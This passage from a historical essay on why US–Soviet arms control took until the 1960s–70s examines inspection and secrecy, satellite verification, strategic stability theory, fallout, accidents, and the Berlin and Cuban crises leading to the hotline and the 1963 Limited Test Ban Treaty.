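The United States no longer stood behind its offers after the reservation, though it had not formally withdrawn them. Lodge, who had to defend the reservation in public, called it "clumsy" and asked Stassen to lift it. He also complained that he could not tell from Stassen's latest paper whether the United States still favoured prohibiting nuclear weapons even as an ultimate aim. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Stassen's group had by then concluded that any substantial disarmament would be against American interests, and that the best goal was to stabilise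 forces at about their present level. This raises the question of whether either government had wanted an agreement, but the technical problem would have existed even if both had.

### Why inspection was dangerous in itself

The Soviet complaint about spying may sometimes have been an excuse, but a government that is keeping an agreement can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Access that proves the government is complying also shows a rival where its forces are and how weak they might be. A rival that learns enough may do better by attacking, or by building weapons of its own, than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this problem the main obstacle to arms control in general.

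Their model has two governments, one that might arm secretly and one that watches it. Leaving out the cost of the secret work, which they assume is small, the watched government will comply if

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × G/S.

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other government detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. The left-hand side is therefore the chance that cheating ends the agreement in that period, through either success or detection. G is what the cheating government gains by succeeding, compared with being caught. S is what the agreement saves the two governments together, compared with having no agreement.

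Suppose λ is 10 percent. If successful cheating is worth five times what the agreement saves, the watcher needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If it is worth only twice the savings, 11 percent is enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few illegal weapons matter more when there are no legal ones.

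So an agreement requires a minimum amount of monitoring, below which a side would gain by cheating. It also has a maximum, beyond which the watcher learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If governments can reach the minimum with their own spies and sensors, they can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors, and a deal is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum.

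Officials on both sides understood the problem. In 1951 CIA analysts warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also reveal more American secrets. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviets mainly feared giving away targets for an attack on their weapons. This fear made particular sense in the 1950s. The Americans had more bombs but knew less about where to drop them, so Open Skies would have removed one of the Soviet Union's few protections. The Soviets would have gained less from photographs of the United States, where much of this information was already public.

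American officials did not much want inspectors either. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse. American demands for inspection are therefore an unreliable measure of how much inspection an agreement needed.

Governments can sometimes design around the problem, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, in the same factory as a permitted one, the SS-25. The two had the same first stage but different-sized second stages. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the canister, so inspectors could identify a banned missile without learning much about the permitted one. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what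 they were protecting. When the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors of ordinary forces in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were, the politicians overruled him.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without this trade-off the two sides would always reach a deal, because enough access can make detection certain. That is plausible for new factories and missiles, but much less so for fissile material made years ago. A bomb's worth of plutonium is about the size of a large orange. Even a government with no other secrets could not prove that it had held none back, because some of the evidence was discarded with the waste decades earlier. Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. The New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes her 2026 book as arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make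 arms control possible.

### What a satellite can count

In August 1960 the secret American satellite programme Corona returned its first film of the Soviet Union. This gave the United States roughly the aerial inspection it had sought through Open Skies, without Soviet permission. The Soviet Union began launching its own photographic satellites in 1962.

Analysts with regular satellite photographs could count missile silos and missile submarines fairly reliably. A silo takes many months to dig, has roads and heaps of earth around it, and cannot be moved. Missile submarines spend a long time in a small number of shipyards, and each has a fixed number of launch tubes. But analysts could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, whether spare missiles were in a warehouse, or how much plutonium was in a vault. Even a count of every silo in the Soviet Union would hardly have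 helped to account for fissile material.

Satellites also reduced the secrecy a state had to give up to reach an agreement. The Soviets could not stop the Americans from photographing their silos, so a limit on silos that relied on the same photographs would expose nothing further. Diplomats came to call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means", meaning a state's own equipment for checking compliance without inspectors on the other side's soil. In the 1972 agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

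Coe and Vaynman test the importance of satellites by comparing SALT with a 1964 American proposal to freeze missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers. The Americans asked for inspectors to check the freeze, including inside factories, and the Soviets refused. One senior American official later said the inspections were hardly more acceptable to his own side. For SALT, the Americans stopped insisting on inspectors, and negotiators limited launchers, which were visible to satellites, instead of the missiles themselves.

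The change in what they counted is strong evidence that observation shaped the 1972 limits, though the timing is less convincing. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between the freeze and SALT to the arrival of satellites, but American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for more than three years when the United States proposed the freeze. Cameras and coverage improved a good deal afterwards, which may have been enough to change American minds. But Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the Soviets had another objection in 1964, that a freeze would have left them with fewer weapons than the Americans.

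### Arsenals or observation

Large arsenals without satellites would probably not have produced the limits of 1972, because adding another 20,000 warheads to the American arsenal of 1955 did not make Soviet missiles easier to count. That arsenal was already big enough for Stassen to accept the risk of a few smuggled bombs, but his plan still needed tens of thousands of observers to check that the Soviets were not preparing an attack, and the Soviets were not going to admit them.

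Some evidence from before the nuclear age supports this. Between the world wars the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could easily see the work. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which were harder to tell apart from civilian planes and men of military age. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how far its military stores had run down.

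It is harder to judge whether satellites would have made arms control possible without large arsenals. If the United States and the Soviet Union had had reliable satellites and only 50 missiles each, they could have checked a ceiling on silos, perhaps more easily than in 1972, because there would have been fewer silos to watch. But they would have worried much more about what the silos held. A side that secretly put three warheads on each missile would have had 150 warheads to aim at the other's 50 silos, and might have hoped to destroy nearly all of them. In 1972 each side had enough warheads, many of them on submarines, to accept a treaty that left warheads uncounted.

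A smaller arsenal would therefore have required a stricter agreement, perhaps a ban on testing missiles with several warheads, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. Such an agreement would have been harder to negotiate, but not obviously impossible. This evidence suggests that observation was nearly a requirement for limits on launchers, and that large arsenals made it easier to tolerate what satellites could not detect. Neither factor explains why the freeze failed in 1964, when the Americans had both satellites and close to 30,000 warheads. The Soviet Union was still far behind in missiles then but had caught up by 1972.

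## Experience with the weapons

Satellites can verify a limit only after officials have decided what to limit. By 1972, American and Soviet officials wanted to cap missile launchers and keep missile defences small, so that each country could still devastate the other after being attacked. Few people in 1946 would have seen why that was desirable. If governments could learn this only from experience, they spent part of the 26-year gap learning it.

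### What counts as learning

A government learns when evidence changes what its officials believe. Its policy can also change without any learning, because a new leader takes over, its interests shift or a rival catches up. For example, the Soviet Union accepted a ceiling on launchers after it had matched the United States in missiles, and its officials may have done so without changing their beliefs.

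The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguishes simple learning, which improves the means to a goal, from complex learning, which changes the goal. An air force that spreads out its bombers because they are easy to hit has done the first. One that gives up on winning a nuclear war has done the second. Nye finds different amounts of learning in five areas:

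- Destructive power: some officers came to doubt that anyone could win a nuclear war. In 1965 the Soviet general Nikolai Talenskii wrote that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than treating such a war as an instrument of politics. But a Soviet lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".
- Control problems: both governments came to worry about a war that neither had ordered. They set up the hotline, and the Americans fitted weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links.
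- Proliferation: in the 1950s the United States exported civil nuclear technology, hoping that the buyers would use it only for peaceful purposes, as Nye recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987). The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until 1959. By 1968 both were sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Arms race stability: American officials decided that missile defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles, and argued this to the Soviets. The two governments limited such defences in 1972.
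- Deterrent force structure: both countries moved missiles into hardened silos and submarines. The US Air Force even picked up an idea from its rival. After watching the Soviets keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, it decided that this might be safe enough.

Much of this evidence is ambiguous, because a government may sign a treaty or build a submarine for reasons unrelated to any change of belief. Looking at when officials learned particular lessons, and what they did next, is more informative.

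### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the details of the miscalculation are still classified. The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, to barely react, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

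The fireball touched the reef, so radioactive debris mixed with pulverised coral and fell as ash. The Nuclear Museum puts the affected area at 7,000 square miles. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 produced much less fallout because its fireball did not reach the ground.

The military evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of its own personnel, and might have kept the matter fairly quiet. But the fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, 14 miles outside the declared danger area. Its 23 crew reached port two weeks later with radiation sickness. Later research estimated their exposure at 290 roentgens, compared with the American limit of 3.9 for atomic workers at the time. One crew member died in September. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, held a press conference to calm the alarm, but told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any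 city.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea before the end of April, arguing that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviets could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. Because this objection was about military advantage, better information about fallout would not have answered it.

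The American commander in the Pacific made the first policy change, increasing the size of the danger area tenfold. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then suspended testing from 1958 to 1961, and in 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute traces the treaty to public fear of fallout, but notes that it took eight years of difficult negotiation after the Soviets first proposed a separate test ban. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the United States and the Soviet Union could go on improving their weapons.

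### Vulnerable bombers

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation it funded, where to put its bomber bases. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible bases by their distance from Soviet targets, gaps in Soviet defences, supplies, and the places from which the Soviets could attack the bases.

The attack on the bases mattered most. In a crisis, the bombers would fly from the United States to overseas bases, where crews would refuel them and load the bombs. The crews parked the bombers close together, near the fuel tanks. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers at those bases (Colby and Gerson, *Strategic Stability*, 2013). The same book gives 120 as the estimated size of the whole Soviet stockpile in 1953, when the United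 States had 1,169 bombs. The Soviets would have struggled to deliver every bomb they owned, but the calculation showed that a tenfold lead might be of little use to the side that was hit first.

Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, thought the answer was to buy more of them. The Air Staff took the study more seriously. A further RAND report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), recommended 50 measures to give bombers in the United States more warning and a better chance of escape. Over the next few years the Air Force spread its bombers out, kept some of them in the air and replaced missiles that took a long time to fuel. The Navy put missiles on submarines. It had been glad to point out how vulnerable the bombers were, since it wanted a larger share of the nuclear budget.

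At first the discovery did not encourage restraint. One remedy for bombers that might not survive on the ground was to launch them before the Soviets attacked, and Eisenhower told his commanders that "prudence would demand" getting them airborne at the first notice of hostile action. In 1955 a panel under his science adviser James Killian predicted that by the mid-1960s each country would be able to destroy the other no matter who struck first. The panel called this situation "fraught with danger" and wanted the United States to put it off for as long as possible, though arms control theorists would soon describe it as stable.

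### Accidents and false alarms

In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown towards the Arctic after false alarms on radar. He said that Soviet radar also picked up meteors and electronic interference. If Soviet bombers took off at each false alarm as well, the two fleets might meet over the ice and each conclude that the other was attacking. His complaint was propaganda, but the danger he described was real. In October 1960 a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland gave a false warning of a missile attack when the moon rose over Norway.

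In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps towards exploding before a simple switch stopped it. Other B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in 1968. All three were on airborne alert, which the Air Force had adopted so that a surprise attack could not catch every bomber on the ground, but which increased the number of accidents. After the 1968 crash the Air Force stopped routine flights with live weapons, which it could do because it now had missiles in silos and the Navy had missiles at sea.

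In 1962 President Kennedy also ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where the main worry was that allied soldiers or a rogue officer might use one. In the 1971 agreement on accidents, the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems.

### Schelling and Halperin's theory

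Wohlstetter's work dealt mainly with American bombers. In the late 1950s several analysts began to ask what a Soviet general with vulnerable bombers would do, partly because they were preparing for a 1958 conference in Geneva on surprise attack. The conference failed because the Americans wanted to discuss inspection and the Soviets wanted to discuss withdrawing troops and weapons. A draft of Wohlstetter's RAND article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, circulated among people preparing for the conference and impressed the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1961 Schelling and a younger colleague, Morton Halperin, published the standard account of the new thinking, *Strategy and Arms Control*.

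Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage *S*. If it strikes first, it suffers only the damage *F* that the rival's surviving weapons can do. Leaving everything else aside, it does better by striking first when

*q* > *F*/*S*.

If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, *F* might be a fifth of *S*, and a 20 percent chance that the rival was about to attack would be enough to justify attacking first. The rival can make the same calculation, and it knows that the first government's suspicion might reach 20 percent. That makes the rival more suspicious in turn, which gives the first government more to fear. The two countries could end up at war even though each wanted only to avoid being hit first.

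If the rival puts its missiles on submarines, *F* rises to perhaps nine-tenths of *S*, and striking first makes sense only if the rival is almost certain to attack. Each government therefore benefits when the *other* side's weapons are safe from attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told surprised senators that he was pleased the Soviets were building forces that could survive an attack.

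This gave enemies something to agree on while they remained armed enemies. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: avoiding a war that neither side wanted, reducing the cost and risk of preparing for one, and limiting the violence if it came. Having fewer weapons might or might not serve these aims. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling accepted the odd consequence that weapons were less aggressive if they could kill civilians but could not hit the enemy's missiles. Missile defences were suspect because a country that struck first could use them to stop the enemy's weakened retaliation.

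The 1972 agreements look much like this theory, since they strictly limited defences and froze the number of launchers. But Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that President Nixon, who signed them, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory's main principles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes the limit on defences to practical problems with the American system, which was expensive, did not work, and could not get money from the Senate. The agreements also did not limit MIRVs or missile accuracy, which did most to make a first strike attractive. According to Cameron, Schelling was complaining by 1985 that arms control had gone wrong by arguing over numbers while ignoring such technology.

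It is also unclear how far the Soviets learned the same lesson. Colby and Gerson note that American analysts largely assumed Soviet leaders would reason as they did, and that the relevant Soviet archives remain closed. Gavin adds that the Soviets found the objection to defences bizarre. The theory probably shaped what the Americans asked for in the talks, and it gave officials a respectable reason to want an agreement, but this does not show that governments agreed because they had learned the lesson.

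### Who knew in 1946

People had foreseen most of the dangers before there was any arsenal. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was finished, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Churchill was hostile, and the two leaders agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated. In June 1945 seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned in the Franck Report that the American monopoly could not last and that using the bomb without warning would set off a race and destroy the trust needed for control. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of the government's senior scientific advisers saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

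In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Bernard Brodie set out the basic idea of deterrence. The military's chief purpose had been to win wars, he wrote, and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The same year, William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* described a future war in which each side would attack the other's nuclear bases before its cities. RAND quantified this problem seven years later.

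So some people foresaw an arms race, deterrence and vulnerable bases without decades of experience with the weapons. But Brodie thought a surprise attack would be pointless if the victim could retaliate, while Borden thought it could be decisive and that nuclear war was close to inevitable. A president in 1946 had no good way of choosing between them. The forecasts look much better in hindsight because we remember the ones that proved right. Experience and later analysis helped to separate the good forecasts from the bad. Deterrence worked if the weapons could survive an attack, and protecting them took money and deliberate effort.

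Officials also did not always act on dangers they knew about. Churchill understood Bohr's warning but rejected it, and the Joint Chiefs knew what Bravo had done when they turned down a pause in testing. In both cases, officials thought they had something to lose. Bravo mattered politically because it gave millions of people outside the government a reason to object.

### Learning with fewer weapons

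People learned about fallout from one explosion, so a country with only ten bombs could have learned the same thing. Careful measurements of lithium-7 might even have shown the designers beforehand that their estimate of the bomb's yield was too low. Radioactive contamination was already known from 1946, when an underwater test at Bikini contaminated target ships so badly that the Navy could not clean them.

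RAND's analysts worked out the lesson about bases on paper, from assumed numbers of Soviet bombs, without any explosions. They also anticipated weapons that did not yet exist. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the planned protection for bombers would be useless against intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully three years later. But the paper stayed inside RAND, and few people took up its point that vulnerable forces would make both sides trigger-happy.

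Accidents are different, because they become more common as armed forces do more with their weapons. If each airborne alert flight had one chance in 20,000 of crashing, twelve flights a day would produce a crash about every four and a half years, while one flight a day would produce one about every 55 years. The owners of a small force would have learned less about accidents, though they would also have had fewer of them. Even with accidents, analysis came before experience in some respects. In 1958, Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the risk of accidental and unauthorised explosions, and their work helped persuade the government to adopt coded locks.

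Officials could therefore have learned most of what they did without large arsenals. The arsenals may have made the lessons harder to ignore, especially for people who would not have believed a calculation. But learning explains the content of the 1972 agreements better than it explains their timing. Members of the new Kennedy administration had Schelling and Halperin's book within weeks of taking office in 1961, and the Navy had already argued that a small number of missiles on submarines would be enough to deter an attack. Yet the American stockpile kept growing until 1967. According to Colby and Gerson, "stability" did not formally appear in the Pentagon's annual memorandum to the president on strategic forces until January 1969.

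## The Berlin and Cuban crises

Nuclear war, which RAND papers had studied in theory, became a real danger in 1961 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin and then over Cuba. In the summer of 1963 they signed the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Western governments had drafted most of the test ban before the Cuban crisis began, which casts doubt on the idea that fear of war produced the agreements. The crisis also did not stop either side from building more missiles.

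### How a crisis could lead to restraint

A crisis might simply frighten leaders. If so, they would likely make concessions they had refused before, even on matters unrelated to the crisis, and concede less as the memory fades.

It might also reveal a danger they had not known about or taken seriously, such as slow messages or a lost pilot. We would then expect narrow agreements aimed at those dangers.

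Or a crisis might give leaders political cover for a proposal they already wanted. Their own views would change little, but the generals, legislators or party colleagues who had blocked it would let it through.

Fear is the hardest of these to establish from documents. Concessions are better evidence of it than letters about the horrors of war, because a leader who wants an agreement for other reasons will also write such letters.

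### Berlin and the return to testing

West Berlin was a Western-held city inside East Germany, and East Germans were leaving for the West through it in large numbers. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city. Kennedy asked for more military spending and called up reserves. In August the East German government closed the border and started building the Berlin Wall. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for most of a day before both sides pulled back.

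The Berlin crisis helped to end the main nuclear restraint then in force. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had observed an informal moratorium on tests since late 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, writes that doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and the desire to win over public opinion troubled the talks throughout. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it was testing again, and by 5 September it had exploded three bombs. Kennedy then ordered underground tests, and in April 1962 he began a series in the atmosphere. The National Security Archive (2003) counts more than 200 American and Soviet tests in those two years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years up to 1958.

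The Berlin crisis probably affected the timing of the Soviet tests more than the decision to hold them. In the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the American official Scoville estimated that the Soviets had been arranging the series since the spring and had been designing weapons for it since 1958.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded in early September by proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere, without inspectors. Khrushchev refused, though the offer was much like the treaty he signed two years later. Fear of war was high at the time, which suggests that it was not enough on its own to produce a test ban.

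Congress did create the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that September, which gave the government a permanent staff for the subject. Kennedy had wanted such a body before he became president, and his disarmament adviser, John McCloy, began work on the legislation before the worst of the crisis. Tension over Berlin did not inspire the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

### Cuba and the hotline

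In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 27 October he offered to end the blockade and publicly promise not to invade Cuba if they did (Unredacted, *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2010). He also privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day. The two governments never turned this bargain into a treaty, and a later American memorandum published by the Office of the Historian calls it an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down".

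The crisis showed both leaders how badly they communicated. The American embassy in Moscow received Khrushchev's letter of 26 October (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962) at 4:43 p.m. local time and passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. Two days later Kennedy answered a Soviet radio broadcast because the official text had not yet arrived. He also had to explain why another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet far east at the height of the crisis. Khrushchev had pointed out that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

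Some of the dangers could not have influenced the diplomacy that followed. American destroyers had dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and the Americans learned only decades later that it had carried a nuclear torpedo.

The hotline is the best example of a crisis leading to an agreement by revealing a danger. It used a pair of teleprinter circuits because written messages gave translators time to work and were harder to misunderstand than speech. The idea was older than the crisis. In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had reported that Khrushchev seemed ready to consider steps against accidental war (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). But the Soviets had tended to treat such measures as part of a plan for general disarmament, which was making no progress. On 5 April 1963 their delegate in Geneva accepted the American proposal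 "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament". The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June, eight months after the crisis.

The hotline took no weapons away from anyone and required no inspection. Neither side had much reason to refuse it once it stood alone.

### A test ban already under way

The test ban has a longer history. In July 1962 Kennedy had advisers review new data on telling underground explosions from earthquakes, as a transcript of the *Meeting on Nuclear Test Ban* records. The two sides then came close to a limited treaty over the next ten weeks:

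- 27 August: Kennedy and Macmillan offer a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space as an alternative to a complete ban.
- 29 August: The Soviet delegate in Geneva says that his government would sign a ban of this kind if everyone also stopped underground tests while they negotiated about them.
- 28 September: In another letter, also published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev suggests limiting that moratorium to five years. He adds that both countries have carried out enough "experimental blasts".
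- 8 October: Kennedy replies that they are "within striking distance" of a limited treaty and proposes to finish it by 1 January 1963.

Six days after Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, a U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba. The treaty the governments signed in August 1963 was the Western draft of August 1962 with two changes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a clause that let countries withdraw.

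Khrushchev was secretly shipping missiles to Cuba when he wrote his September letter, so he may have been trying to keep the Americans calm. But he had a reason unrelated to Cuba to want a test ban. He had told Thompson in July that he hoped for an agreement after the American tests, and seemed to mean after the next Soviet series as well. By the end of 1962 both sides had run the tests they most wanted. A Soviet official later claimed, with some credibility, that the Soviet Union had all it needed to maintain its defences.

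Historians who give the crisis more credit can point to what the leaders wrote afterwards. In their letters of 28 October, the day they settled the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both turned to disarmament. Kennedy hoped for real progress "as we step back from danger". At New Year, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962) called for work on problems that might cause new crises. The Office of the Historian describes the crisis as an alarm to both leaders, and the National Security Archive says it increased their interest in a test ban.

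*Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the new American arms control agency, found no immediate or dramatic change in Soviet positions after the Cuban crisis. In the UN General Assembly, Soviet diplomats went on attacking the Western proposals for a partial test ban. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that after Cuba, ending tests was "a far simpler question", and he accepted two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil as part of a complete ban. This concession only returned the Soviets to an earlier position, since they had accepted about three inspections in 1960 and withdrawn the offer in 1961.

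Bloomfield and colleagues think the crisis had a less direct effect. The Soviet Union was falling behind in long-range missiles and its economic growth was slowing. It could try to catch up quickly or seek calmer relations with the West. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was an attempt to catch up quickly, and when it failed, Khrushchev had fewer reasons to put off an agreement. He may well have been frightened, but this explanation does not depend on it.

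In *MAD, not Marx*, Craig and Radchenko (2018) use Soviet archives to trace Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war to the mid-1950s. In 1954 he telephoned the physicist Igor Kurchatov about an article warning that a large nuclear war would annihilate both sides, and Kurchatov told him that the article understated the danger. By early 1956 Soviet leaders were privately saying that everyone would die in such a war. Khrushchev later provoked confrontations over Berlin and Cuba anyway. Craig and Radchenko conclude that leaders who build weapons and start crises still find a way to step back when war looks close. That would explain how the Cuban crisis ended, but it gives no reason to expect fewer weapons afterwards.

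### Three inspections or seven

A complete ban had to cover underground tests, and seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to a sample of unexplained tremors. Their early figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to check a fifth of such tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year.

| Period | American request per year | Soviet offer per year |
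|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | About 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | None |

Suppose that five of the 100 tremors were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31 percent chance, and 20 would have a 68 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors, and improving seismographs left fewer unexplained ones to check. Still, there is no obvious technical reason to accept seven inspections but not three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which draws lessons from the dispute for agreements on AI, calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

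A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made the politics worse. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. Kuznetsov came away thinking the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide agreed. Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer, but Kennedy told him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that no such offer existed. A Soviet official, Zhukov, told the American editor Norman Cousins that the leaders in Moscow felt "hoodwinked" (Rusk, *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*).

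The two sides disagreed about the number of inspections and about what inspectors could do when they arrived. The gap in numbers, between three and seven a year, looks small, and the National Security Archive says that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. In an April 1963 letter to Khrushchev, published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that it should be possible to settle the difference and suggested a quota for several years instead of an annual one. A newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, mentioned 30 inspections over seven years, or a little over four a year. But the Soviets wanted to fix the number first and the procedures later, and the Americans wanted the reverse, so a compromise on the number would not have resolved the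 disagreement over procedures.

In July 1962, Thompson thought Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most, and probably none, because he wanted to hide how weak the Soviet Union was. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered this weakness. The Soviet Union was no stronger after the Cuban crisis, and although Kennedy was willing to restrict what inspectors saw on the way to a site, Khrushchev still regarded them as spies. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections.

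The post-crisis goodwill therefore did not extend to letting foreign inspectors into the country. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the arms control agency's own account, says that disagreement over verifying an underground ban made a complete treaty impossible in 1963. The negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty covering the places where each side could detect tests from outside the other's territory.

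### Who needed political cover

Khrushchev dropped his demand for an underground moratorium on 2 July 1963, more than eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the delay makes it hard to attribute the change to fear alone. He had liked Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June, calling it the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet quarrel with China was also reaching a crisis, and a test ban would isolate the Chinese, who were determined to test a bomb. Kennedy, too, wanted a ban partly to put pressure on China, and the Soviets worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons.

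Zhukov told Cousins that Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West, or Soviet policy would have to change. In Zhukov's account, Khrushchev needed a treaty to protect himself at home. His retreat from Cuba is unlikely to have made him look stronger to his critics, and it may have increased that need.

Kennedy, by contrast, was harder to accuse of weakness because he had just forced the Soviets to back down. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in all environments to stay ahead. Kennedy was still discussing their opposition at a White House meeting on 9 July, according to the Acronym Institute (2007). The Chiefs supported the treaty only after he accepted conditions, including continued testing and better monitoring. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground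 tests in the month of the signing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Cuban crisis may have won over some senators, but so had years of protest about fallout, and Kennedy's concessions to the military won much of the remaining support. These concessions also weakened the treaty as a limit on weapons. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to restrain the superpowers but made it more expensive for other countries to develop bombs. Some underground tests later leaked radioactive debris. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes an informal understanding between the two governments not to criticise each other in public, even though American officials considered certain Soviet leaks "technical violations". Both governments could tolerate small leaks because they did not change the military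 balance.

### The build-up after Cuba

The Soviet government also drew a different lesson from Cuba, where a country with far more long-range missiles and a stronger navy had forced it to retreat. According to a well-known story, Kuznetsov told McCloy soon afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Over the next ten years, the number of Soviet strategic warheads grew about eightfold.

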